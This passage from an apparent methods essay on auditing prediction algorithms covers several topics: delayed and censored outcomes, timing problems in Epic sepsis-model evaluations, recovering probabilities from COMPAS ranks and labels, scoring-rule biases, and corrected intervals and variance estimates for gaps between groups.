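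The test requires care, because groups that differ in how common the outcome is usually differ in other ways too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the area under the ROC curve does not depend on the prevalence of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But in their data the area was 0.95 for the less urgent emergency patients, 0.1 percent of whom had sepsis, and 0.74 for those needing immediate care, 18 percent of whom had it. The two groups also differed in how ill the patients without sepsis were. In the most urgent group even these patients are very ill, which makes them harder for a model to distinguish from those with sepsis.

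### Outcomes that arrive late

When an audit waits for the full window, even its newest predictions are old. When Baumeister and colleagues replayed the COMPAS records in order, they had no results for the first two years. A defendant can be arrested again the day after a screening, but a high score cannot be confirmed as a false positive until two years have passed without a new arrest. Their method therefore waits 730 days in every case, even when the defendant reoffends on the first day.

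Using outcomes as they come in gives too much weight to the quick ones. Suppose a lender granted 200 loans a year ago and another 200 six months ago. In each batch, 10 percent of the loans default in the first six months and another 10 percent in the next six, so the true one-year default rate is 20 percent. So far, the older batch has had 40 defaults and the newer one 20.

| Method | Defaults | Loans counted | Default rate |
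|---|---|---|---|
| Count loans that defaulted or completed the year | 60 | 220 | 27% |
| Count all loans, and treat open ones as repaid | 60 | 400 | 15% |
| Count only loans granted a year ago | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| Count all loans, with weights for missing follow-up | 80 | 400 | 20% |

The top row is ProPublica's rule. Statisticians call a case *censored* when observation stops before its outcome is known, as with the 180 open loans in the newer batch. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* explains that simply dropping censored cases leaves too large a share of cases in which the event came early.

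The weights in the bottom row correct for this, using a method described in *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*. The auditor estimates G(t), the probability that a case is still under observation at time t after the prediction. A case with an event at time t inside the window gets a weight of 1/G(t), a case that completes the window gets one divided by G at the end of the window, and a censored case gets zero. In the example, G is 1 for the first six months and 0.5 after that. Each of the 40 early defaults counts once. Each of the 20 late defaults and 160 repaid loans counts twice, to stand in for the 180 open loans. The weighted total is 80 defaults out of 400 loans.

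The same weights work for each cell of a confusion table. With them, the auditor can use early defaults from both batches, but must assume that the newer loans will turn out like the older ones. If the lender has relaxed its standards since, the estimate will be too low. Excluding the newer loans avoids that assumption, but then the audit covers only the older batch.

Some algorithms also revise their predictions while everyone waits for the outcome. Grzenda, Gomes and Bifet, in *Performance measures for evolving predictions under delayed labelling classification*, distinguish *initial accuracy*, based on the prediction made when a case arrives, from *final accuracy*, based on the last prediction before the outcome. They propose a measure for the period in between. They divide each case's waiting time into B equal parts (100 in their experiments), calculate the accuracy Λ(b) of the predictions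 in each part, and take a weighted average:

Ψ = Σ Λ(b) · (1/α)^(b/B) / Σ (1/α)^(b/B)

The sums run from b = 0, the initial prediction, to b = B, the last part of the wait. With α = 1, every part counts equally, which suits a display of bus arrival times. With α = 2, the initial prediction counts twice as much as the last part. Higher values of α suit bankruptcy forecasts, which are of little use once the company is about to fail.

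This choice can reverse the ranking of two methods. On a task of predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall at least a day ahead, a trivial method that repeats the last known outcome had an initial accuracy of 49.8 percent and a final accuracy of 85.4 percent. A method that looks for similar past cases scored 64.4 and 71.6 percent. The trivial method had the highest final accuracy of the seven methods tested, presumably because by then it could copy the immediately preceding price movement. With α = 2, it scored 51.9 percent, against 63.0 percent for the other method. The final accuracy is therefore irrelevant to someone who has to buy electricity a day ahead. In general, an audit should score the prediction that people had when they made their decision.

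### Predictions made after doctors had acted

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much this can matter. Epic sells record-keeping software to hospitals, and its model gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Early treatment saves lives, so the model is most useful if it warns doctors before they suspect sepsis themselves.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the original version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a chosen moment, counted 6 or more as an alert, and then repeated the test with earlier moments. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis. In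 85 percent of sepsis cases, doctors placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria.

| Predictions counted | Area under the ROC curve | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Random scores would achieve an area of 0.5, so the model went from apparently good to useless. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions. Antibiotics were one of those inputs.

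This is probably only part of the explanation. Earlier predictions are harder for any model because less information is available. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no doctors' orders, and its area also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a drop of 0.15 for Epic's model. Taking each patient's highest score may also have lowered the area for Epic's model. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while half the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours and so had many more chances to get a high score.

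Epic responded that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published evidence of better outcomes for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Outcomes could improve even if the model's alerts detect nothing new, because an alert might speed up treatment that a doctor is already considering.

The second version of Epic's model does much better on this test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. But doctors could see the alerts, and an alert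 may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis. This could make the model look more accurate than it is.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the second version without showing anyone the scores. Using the same definition of sepsis, they found no drop in the area when they counted only predictions made before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test. A measure of how often alerts are correct rose, however, so the lactate restriction probably changed the mix of patients as well as the timing of the predictions.

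The choice of unit also made a large difference in a study of the second version at three Boston-area hospitals. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model on the same 31,951 stays in two ways. Counting each stay once, by its highest score, gave an area of 0.86 and six false alerts per true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an area of 0.62 and 24 false alerts per true one.

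Tuttle and colleagues argue that the method of counting stays is biased. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay. Clinicians can't apply this rule at the bedside because they would need to know in advance who will develop sepsis and when. The difference was smaller in Wong and colleagues' study, where the area under the curve was still between 0.75 and 0.86 when they scored individual predictions over the next four hours. The four health systems in that study had each tuned the model to their own patients, while the Boston-area study used the standard version.

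Measured accuracy also depends on the length of the follow-up window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tests the original version of the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31 percent) involved sepsis at some point, but 7.6 percent did within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes.

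Even the recorded time of onset can be disputed. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. Most audits would count a prediction made three hours before the recorded onset as early, but these clinicians would typically have started treatment four hours before that prediction.

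Finally, an audit can lose cases because the algorithm had not yet made a usable prediction. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30 percent of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The researchers set the alert threshold there so that the model caught 60 percent of the remaining cases, or 42 percent of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

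## Recovering the algorithm's probabilities from its recorded outputs

Once each prediction has an outcome, an auditor can count how many predictions were right. To calculate a Brier or logarithmic score, the auditor also needs the probability that the algorithm gave to each outcome. If the log includes that probability, the auditor can use it directly, without an estimation function. Rounding can still distort the score. If a lender logs a 0.997 probability of repayment as 1.00 and the borrower defaults, the logarithmic score is minus infinity instead of −5.8.

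An auditor can also recover the probability from a raw score on another scale if the developer documents the conversion. Logistic regression, for example, computes a number z and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a logged z of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 80 percent.

### Samples, labels and ranks

Without the probability or a conversion formula, the auditor has to work from one of these:

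- A *sampled output*. The algorithm draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, as in Kinney's definition.
- A *label*. The algorithm compares its probability with a threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent, it logs "repay" every time for a probability of 80 percent, and every time for 51 percent too.
- A *rank*. The algorithm reports where a case stands relative to others, as COMPAS does with its scores from 1 to 10.

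Running the algorithm repeatedly on the same input helps recover its probabilities only if it samples its outputs from them. An algorithm that applies a threshold might give repayment a probability of 80 percent and still output "repay" in all of a thousand runs. The observed frequency of 100 percent is correct for the label, but it is not the algorithm's probability of repayment.

Labels do limit the score. On Kinney's version of the Brier score, 0 is best and −2 is worst. With a 50 percent threshold, a correct label means a score between −0.5 and 0, and a wrong label means a score between −2 and −0.5. The lender's log of five loans had three correct labels and two wrong ones, so the average could be anywhere from −1.1 to −0.2. A constant forecast of 50 percent scores −0.5, which is within the limits whatever the share of wrong labels, so labels alone can't show whether an algorithm's probabilities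 score better or worse than that forecast.

To get a single figure, the auditor has to choose an estimation function, and each option relies on an assumption.

| Estimation function | What the auditor does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | counts how often each output followed exactly the same input | outputs are independent random draws |
| Pooling | counts outputs across a group of similar inputs | the algorithm gives the whole group nearly the same probabilities |
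| Smoothing | adds a few imaginary outputs to each count | the probabilities are not far from a chosen starting value |
| Fitted model | fits a formula that predicts the recorded output from the input | the probabilities vary with the input in the way the formula allows |
| Fixed conversion table | replaces each label or rank with a preset probability | the table is right for this algorithm |

### The error in observed frequencies

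Suppose the log holds k sampled outputs for the same input, and the algorithm gives a particular output probability p. The observed frequency p̂ is the number of times that output appears, divided by k. Its average over repeated samples is p, so it is an unbiased estimate of p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)/k.

The Brier score squares the frequency's distance from 1 (for the outcome that occurred) or from 0 (for the others), and squaring turns harmless scatter into bias. The average of (p̂ − 1)² is (p − 1)² plus the variance of p̂, and the average of p̂² is p² plus the same variance. Adding up all the possible outputs gives

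expected estimated score = true score − Σ p(1 − p)/k

If an algorithm gives 0.8 to the outcome that occurred and 0.2 to the other, its true score is −(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.08. The sum of p(1 − p) over the two outputs is 0.32.

| Outputs per input (k) | Expected estimate | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.400 | −0.08 |
| 2 | −0.240 | −0.08 |
| 10 | −0.112 | −0.08 |
| 100 | −0.083 | −0.08 |

With a single output, the estimated probability is always 0 or 1, so the estimated score is 0 when the output was right and −2 when it was wrong. The average score is then minus twice the error rate, so the Brier score gives no more information than a count of mistakes.

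This bias can also reverse a comparison. Suppose 70 percent of a group of similar-looking borrowers repay. One algorithm gives each of them a 70 percent chance of repaying, which is correct, and a second gives each a 100 percent chance. Their true scores are −0.42 and −0.60. With one output per borrower, their expected estimated scores are −0.84 and −0.60, so the second algorithm appears better. The first has the higher expected estimate only when there are at least three outputs per borrower. The reversal can happen even though the scoring rule is strictly proper, because the auditor is applying it to the wrong probabilities.

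### A correction from two outputs

If there are at least two outputs per input, the auditor can remove the bias. The average of p̂(1 − p̂) is p(1 − p)(k − 1)/k, so dividing by k − 1 instead of k gives an unbiased estimate of the error term:

corrected score = estimated score + Σ p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1)

With two outputs and a 0.8 chance of the right one, there are three possible results.

| Outputs that match the outcome | Chance | Estimated score | Correction | Corrected score |
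|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 64% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 32% | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| neither | 4% | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The corrected scores average 0.04 × −2 = −0.08, which is the true score. The corrected score for any one input is a poor estimate because it never equals −0.08. Averaging over thousands of inputs removes most of the scatter without reintroducing the bias.

Logs rarely contain the same input twice, so in practice the correction is mainly useful to an auditor who can re-run the model. It requires only two runs per input, whereas keeping the bias below 0.01 for every two-outcome forecast without it would take 50. The runs must be independent. If the server stores its first answer and returns it again, the two outputs will always agree, the correction will be zero, and the algorithm will appear to give one outcome a probability of 1 for every input.

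### Why the logarithmic score fails

Observed frequencies cause a worse problem for the logarithmic score. If the outcome that occurred is not among the k outputs, its estimated probability is zero and the score is minus infinity. For an algorithm that assigns probability 0.8 to the outcome that occurred, this happens 20 percent of the time with one output and about once in 3,000 times with five. In an audit of 1,000 such inputs with five outputs each, the chance of at least one zero is still 27 percent, and a single zero makes the audit's average score minus infinity.

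No correction for a fixed k can fix this, because the average of anything calculated from k outputs is a polynomial in p of degree at most k, and the logarithm is not a polynomial. Two outputs are enough for the Brier score because it is quadratic in p.

An auditor who can keep re-running the model can avoid this problem by letting the number of runs vary. The auditor runs the model until it outputs the outcome that occurred, on run N, and records a score of −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), or 0 if N is 1. The average of this score is exactly ln p, where p is the model's probability for that outcome. For p = 0.8, the score is 0 in 80 percent of cases, −1 in 16 percent and −1.5 in 3.2 percent, and the average over all possible values of N is ln 0.8, or about −0.223. An outcome with a probability of 0.001 takes about 1,000 runs on average.

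### Error rates from a single output

Error rates are easier to estimate because they are linear in the probabilities. Kinney's false negative rate for a group is the average probability of a negative prediction among the group's actual positives. Replacing each probability with an estimate that is right on average gives a group average that is also right on average. With one output per input, the estimate is 1 for a negative prediction and 0 for a positive one, so the calculation gives the ordinary false negative rate.

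In the loan log, the real default probabilities of group A's three repayers averaged 40 percent, but the log has one "default" among the three, or 33 percent. If the outputs were random draws, other logs could have had 0, 67 or 100 percent, and the average over all possible logs would be 40 percent. The random draws alone give the estimate a standard error of 25 percentage points. With 1,000 repayers in the group, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points.

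The difference between two groups' rates is unbiased for the same reason, but its absolute value, which Kinney's formula uses, is biased.

An auditor with one sampled output per case can therefore validly report error rates and signed gaps, but not a Brier or logarithmic score. The result also depends on the outputs being samples, so it does not apply when someone has invented probabilities for labels or ranks.

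### Pooling, smoothing and fitted models

When inputs don't repeat, an auditor can pool similar ones, such as all applicants with one missed payment and an income between 30,000 and 35,000. This gives large counts but hides any differences between the probabilities the algorithm assigned within the group. If it gave half the group a 90 percent chance of repaying and the other half 50 percent, the pooled estimate would be 70 percent for everyone.

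If the algorithm was right about both halves, its true Brier score is −0.34, and the pooled estimate of −0.42 understates its accuracy. If both halves repay 70 percent of the time, the true score is −0.50, and the same estimate overstates its accuracy. The auditor can't tell from the pooled counts which case is true. Comparing repayment rates in narrower groups would help if the algorithm's distinctions correlate with something recorded in the log.

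Smoothing keeps estimates away from zero, so the logarithmic score is always finite. A common version for two possible outputs adds one imaginary output of each kind, so that eight "repay" outputs in ten become nine in twelve, or 75 percent. But this pulls every estimate towards 50 percent, which can add more error than it prevents. For the algorithm that gives 0.8 to the right outcome, smoothed estimates from ten outputs give an expected Brier score of −0.147, further from the true −0.08 than the unsmoothed −0.112. Their expected logarithmic score is −0.298, compared with a true score of −0.223.

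A fitted model uses the outputs recorded for all the inputs to estimate the probabilities for each one. Kinney's example of an estimation function is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the probabilities that make the recorded outputs most probable. Without a restriction linking the inputs, maximum likelihood returns the observed frequencies, so an input with a single recorded output gets a probability of 100 percent for that output. Only the restriction lets the model share information across inputs, for example by requiring the log-odds of "repay" to rise in a straight line with income.

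If the outputs are labels from a threshold, even a sensible restriction can fail. When a model separates the "repay" cases from the "default" cases perfectly, maximum likelihood pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 rather than leaving them at values like 80 percent.

### Kinney's conversion of the COMPAS scores

COMPAS gives ranks rather than probabilities, so Kinney used a fixed table to convert them. He multiplied each score by 0.1 to get the probability of reoffending, except that a 10 became 0.9999 to avoid an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. With this table, COMPAS beats a constant forecast of 50 percent on the Brier score but loses to it on the logarithmic score.

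An obvious possible cause is the probability of 0.9999 assigned to a score of 10. A person with that score and no new arrest adds ln 0.0001 = −9.21 to the log score, as much as 13 people under the constant forecast. The same person with a score of 9 would have added only −2.30.

Published figures let us check this. QuantEcon's *Case Study*, a teaching exercise, gives the rate of new arrests at each score for the 6,787 Black, white and Hispanic defendants in the file. We can work out the number of people behind each rate from its decimals, and the results by race add up to the counts of right and wrong predictions in Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*.

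| COMPAS score | People | New arrest | Observed rate | Kinney's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,275 | 281 | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 867 | 268 | 31% | 20% |
| 3 | 705 | 265 | 38% | 30% |
| 4 | 722 | 308 | 43% | 40% |
| 5 | 658 | 315 | 48% | 50% |
| 6 | 615 | 347 | 56% | 60% |
| 7 | 577 | 341 | 59% | 70% |
| 8 | 499 | 340 | 68% | 80% |
| 9 | 498 | 348 | 70% | 90% |
| 10 | 371 | 286 | 77% | 99.99% |

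Applying Kinney's table to these counts gives scores of −0.462 and −0.747, close to the −0.459 and −0.740 that Kinney reported for 7,212 people. The 85 people with a score of 10 and no new arrest are 1.3 percent of the total but account for 15 percent of the logarithmic penalty. Changing only the probability assigned to a score of 10, from 0.9999 to 0.99, moves the logarithmic score to −0.689, against −0.693 for the constant forecast, so COMPAS then beats the constant forecast on both rules. Kinney's finding that COMPAS beats it on only one rule therefore depends on the third and fourth decimal places of a probability that did not come from COMPAS.

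Even without the 0.9999, COMPAS scores −0.689, no better than a constant forecast of 46 percent, the average rate in these data. The table's other probabilities are also too extreme. It gives 10 percent to people with a score of 1, of whom 22 percent had a new arrest, and 90 percent to people with a score of 9, of whom 70 percent did.

### Other conversions

The same counts can be used to compare several conversion tables. The last three columns apply Kinney's equal-opportunity measure. They give the average estimated probability of a new arrest among Black and white defendants who did not have one, and the gap between the two averages in percentage points.

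| Conversion | Brier | Logarithmic | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinney's table | −0.462 | −0.747 | 44% | 30% | 13.6 |
| Kinney's table, with 0.99 for a score of 10 | −0.462 | −0.689 | 44% | 30% | 13.6 |
| Midpoints (5%, 15%, … 95%) | −0.466 | −0.692 | 39% | 25% | 13.6 |
| Observed rate at each score | −0.436 | −0.626 | 45% | 36% | 8.6 |
| 0% for scores 1–4, 100% for 5–10 | −0.696 | minus infinity | 45% | 23% | 21.4 |
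| 50% for everyone | −0.500 | −0.693 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The Brier score is fairly stable across the first four rows, but the logarithmic score is not. I did not expect the gap to vary so much.

The gap ranges from 8.6 to 21.4 points for the same people, scores and outcomes. Adding the same amount to every probability doesn't change the gap, so the midpoints give the same 13.6 points. The observed rates shrink the gap because they are closer together. A cut-off widens it, because scores of 4 and 5 end up as far apart as scores of 1 and 10.

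The cut-off row is ProPublica's method, and it suits an official who acts only on the label "higher risk". No row is clearly right for an official who reads the score itself, so an auditor should then report the gap under more than one table.

### Ranks and refitted probabilities

A decile score ranks a person against a reference population, a tenth of which falls in each decile, so a score of 3 does not imply a 30 percent chance of anything. Elements of Data Science reports that 1,440 of 7,214 people in Broward County (20 percent) scored 1 and 383 (5 percent) scored 10, so the ranks evidently refer to some other population. If arrests fell by half everywhere, every true probability would drop, but the ranks could stay the same.

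Using the observed arrest rate at each score avoids arbitrary numbers, and no other table of ten probabilities can score better on these outcomes under either rule. Fitting the ten probabilities to the same 6,787 people used to score them improves the result by only 0.001 or 0.002. The more serious problem is that the auditor has used the outcomes to correct the algorithm before evaluating it. If COMPAS had numbered its scores backwards, with 10 for the safest defendants, the refitted table would still score −0.436 and −0.626. These figures measure how well the scores sort people into groups with different arrest rates. They don't measure whether the algorithm's own probabilities were right, because the probabilities in the table come from the outcomes.

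Refitting also carries over any errors in the recorded outcomes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* shows that the 998 people included by mistake raised the rate of new arrests at all ten scores. If they were spread across the scores like the other people with a new arrest, the correct rates would be about 16 percent for a score of 1 and 70 percent for a score of 10, instead of 22 and 77 percent.

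Using a single table for everyone also assumes that a score corresponds to the same probability in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) plotted the rate of new arrests at each score for Black and white defendants and found that the rates matched well. The match is not exact, however. Among people who scored 3, QuantEcon's rates are 42 percent for Black defendants and 34 percent for white defendants. Fitting a separate table to each group widens the gap in the comparison above from 8.6 to 10.8 points.

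An auditor could instead take the table from another place, so that it doesn't depend on the outcomes under audit. New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, reported rearrest rates for people assessed with a version of COMPAS for probation, ranging from 17.5 percent for minimum supervision to 57.3 percent for high supervision. These figures can't simply replace Kinney's table, because they are grouped by supervision level rather than decile, and people on probation differ from people awaiting trial. But they do make 99.99 percent look implausible for any large group.

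### Which mistake the gap describes

Because Kinney's positive class is people who did *not* reoffend, all the gaps above concern the mistake that ProPublica called a false positive.

If reoffending were the positive class, the measure would become the average estimated chance of *no* new arrest among people who had one. With the same conversion table, that is 37 percent for Black defendants and 52 percent for white defendants. The formula ignores which group's figure is higher, so the result would be −0.147, very close to the −0.136 under Kinney's choice. But the −0.147 would reflect white defendants whom COMPAS rated too low, while the −0.136 reflects Black defendants whom it rated too high.

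## Measuring accuracy and gaps between groups

Auditors estimate each group's error rate from a limited number of people, whether they use recorded labels or recovered probabilities. Common ways of summarising the gap between these rates tend to exaggerate it.

### Intervals for one batch of cases

For a fixed batch of cases, the calculation has five steps:

1. Count the people in each group to whom the measure applies. For a false negative rate, this is the number of actual positives, which may be far smaller than the group.
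2. Divide the number of errors by that count, n, to get the rate p̂.
3. Calculate the standard error of each rate, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).
4. Calculate an interval for each rate.
5. Subtract one rate from the other, in an order chosen beforehand, and keep the sign. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

ProPublica's counts for COMPAS show the result for false positive rates, with a new arrest as the positive outcome.

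| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 | |
| Of these, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 | |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 points |
| Standard error | 1.2 points | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 95% interval | 42.5 to 47.1% | 21.3 to 25.6% | 18.2 to 24.5 points |

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation of this gap.

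Checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether their error rates differ. Suppose 80 of 200 people in one group and 60 of 200 in another get a wrong prediction. The intervals for the two error rates are 33 to 47 percent and 24 to 36 percent, which overlap, but the interval for the 10-point difference runs from 0.7 to 19.3 points, which excludes zero.

The standard error of an average score, such as the Brier score, is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by √n. On Kinney's version of the Brier score, the algorithm averaged −0.40 over the lender's five loans, with a standard error of 0.19. A constant forecast scores −0.50, which is within one standard error of that average, so five loans are too few to show that the algorithm would beat a constant forecast on other applicants.

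### When counts are small

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the *Wald interval*. It fails badly when counts are small, because the standard error is calculated from the estimated rate. In the loan log, group B had only one repayer, and the algorithm did not make a false negative for that person. The estimated false negative rate is therefore zero, which makes the standard error zero, and the Wald interval runs from 0 to 0 percent.

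Even a group with 20 actual positives has a 36 percent chance of showing no false negatives when the true false negative rate is 5 percent. The Wald interval then runs from 0 to 0 and excludes the true rate, so a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true rate at most 64 percent of the time.

A minimum sample size does not fully solve the problem. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) call the Wald interval's coverage "chaotic" and the usual textbook rules for when to trust it defective. In one of their examples, which *Poor performance of Wald CIs for proportions* recounts, the true rate is 20 percent and the interval covers it more often with 30 cases than with 98.

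For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which comes from a Bayesian calculation. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error here uses the candidate rate p, so it doesn't become zero when the estimate is zero. When no errors are observed, the interval runs from 0 to 16 percent for 20 people and from 0 to 79 percent for one person.

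The Wald interval for a difference has the same weakness. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, find that it performs poorly unless the samples are large. Newcombe's method is a good replacement that an auditor can calculate by hand. It takes the Wilson limits for each rate, l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, and combines them:

lower limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

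upper limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

This gives an interval from −51 to 79 points for the loan log's 33-point gap in false negative rates. The Wald interval runs from −20 to 87 points, but it treats group B's rate as exactly known.

The choice of interval method quickly matters less as the counts grow. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* compares 36 events among 154 people with 12 among 77. For the difference in proportions, the Wald interval is −2.7 to 18.3 percentage points and Newcombe's is −3.6 to 17.5.

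### Why absolute gaps are too large

Kinney's equal-opportunity measure, like many others, uses the absolute difference between two rates. Random errors in a signed difference cancel out on average. Taking the absolute value makes negative differences positive, so the errors no longer cancel.

Suppose an algorithm has a true false negative rate of 30 percent in each of two groups, and each group has 50 actual positives. The signed difference between the estimated rates averages zero, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/50), or 9.2 percentage points. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. An audit will therefore show an absolute gap of about 7 points on average, even though the true rates are equal.

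| Actual positives per group | Average absolute gap if the true gap is 0 | If it is 5 points | If it is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 20.1 |
| 500 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Taking the absolute value exaggerates the gap most when the true gap is small compared with the standard error. When the true gap is large, the estimate rarely has the wrong sign, so taking the absolute value changes little. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting the signed difference and its interval.

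### Summaries of many groups

With ten or forty groups there are too many signed differences to read, and people usually want a single number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six candidates:

- the difference between the best and worst group
- the ratio of the best to the worst
- the largest distance of any group from the average
- the average distance from the average
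- the variance across groups
- the generalized entropy index, a measure borrowed from research on economic inequality

Five of these were already used in research papers or fairness software. The sixth, the variance, was their own addition, chosen because its bias has an exact formula.

One simulation divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, drew the algorithm's successes at random from known true rates, and repeated this 1,000 times. All six summaries of the variation between groups were too high on average. The error grew with the number of groups because each group got smaller. A company that compared its model's accuracy across 15 age bands and 40 languages could therefore conclude that language was the bigger problem even if the true variation was identical.

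If an algorithm's true accuracy is 80 percent in each of 100 groups of 50 people, chance alone will typically put the highest and lowest estimated accuracies about 28 points apart.

For the variance, the bias follows in a few lines. Let Yₖ be the observed rate in group k, μₖ its true rate and σₖ its standard error, with K groups in all. The observed variance is Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)²/(K − 1), and the sum in it equals ΣYₖ² − KȲ². As with the Brier score in the previous section, squaring adds the variance, so the average of Yₖ² is μₖ² + σₖ². If the groups are independent, the average of KȲ² is Kμ̄² + Σσₖ²/K. Subtracting and dividing by K − 1 gives

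average observed variance = true variance + Σσₖ²/K

The excess variance is the average squared standard error. In the example with 100 equal groups, it is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the observed rates have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points even though the true rates are identical.

The remedy is to estimate each σₖ² by Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ and subtract the average of these estimates from the observed variance. The statistician William Cochran proposed this correction in 1954 for a different purpose. Lum and colleagues set the difference to zero if it is negative.

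They then needed an interval, and the obvious tool failed. The *bootstrap* imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples from the data itself, with replacement, and recalculating the figure each time. The middle 95 percent of the results serves as the interval. But the observed rate in each group already differs from the true rate by chance, and resampling adds a second layer of chance on top. The variance of a resampled rate is

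2μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ − μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ²

which is nearly double the original. Cochran's correction removes only one of the two layers, so every resampled estimate is still too high on average. The *double-corrected* estimator removes both:

1. In each group, draw nₖ people with replacement and calculate the rate Yₖ*.
2. Calculate the variance of these rates across the groups.
3. For each group, calculate 2Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ − Yₖ*(1 − Yₖ*)/nₖ², and average the results.
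4. Subtract that average from the variance in step 2.
5. Repeat several hundred times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Lum and colleagues checked how often each kind of 95 percent interval contained the true variance, with 5,000 people divided into 100 groups. The groups either all had 50 people or varied in size from 10 to 90, and their true rates were either all 80 percent or spread from 10 to 90 percent.

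| Group sizes and true rates | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros are striking: when the algorithm treated every group equally, the ordinary bootstrap never once included the truth.

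The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset, which has 1994 census records for 48,842 Americans, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was 87.3 percent accurate on the 30 percent of records kept for testing. They then measured how much its true positive rate, the share of high earners it correctly identified, varied between five racial groups and between eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals for this variation excluded zero for both race and age, which looks like firm evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

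The first result wasn't good evidence of a disparity, because the variance of a set of noisy rates is always positive and its interval will exclude zero almost regardless of whether the true rates differ. But the second result doesn't show that the model worked equally well for everyone, because some groups were too small for the data to establish a disparity or rule out a serious one. American Indians and Eskimos, as the dataset labels them, made up 0.9 percent of the test records, or about 130 people, and only the high earners among them count towards the true positive rate. The oldest age group had about 15 people.

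### How many cases an audit needs

It is better to find this out before collecting the data. The *power* of an audit is the chance that it will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists, where "detect" means that the 95 percent interval excludes zero. For 80 percent power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

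where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates. For false negative rates of 27.5 and 32.5 percent, a 5-point gap around 30 percent, this gives about 1,300. These have to be actual positives. If only 10 percent of people are positive, the audit needs about 13,000 people per group.

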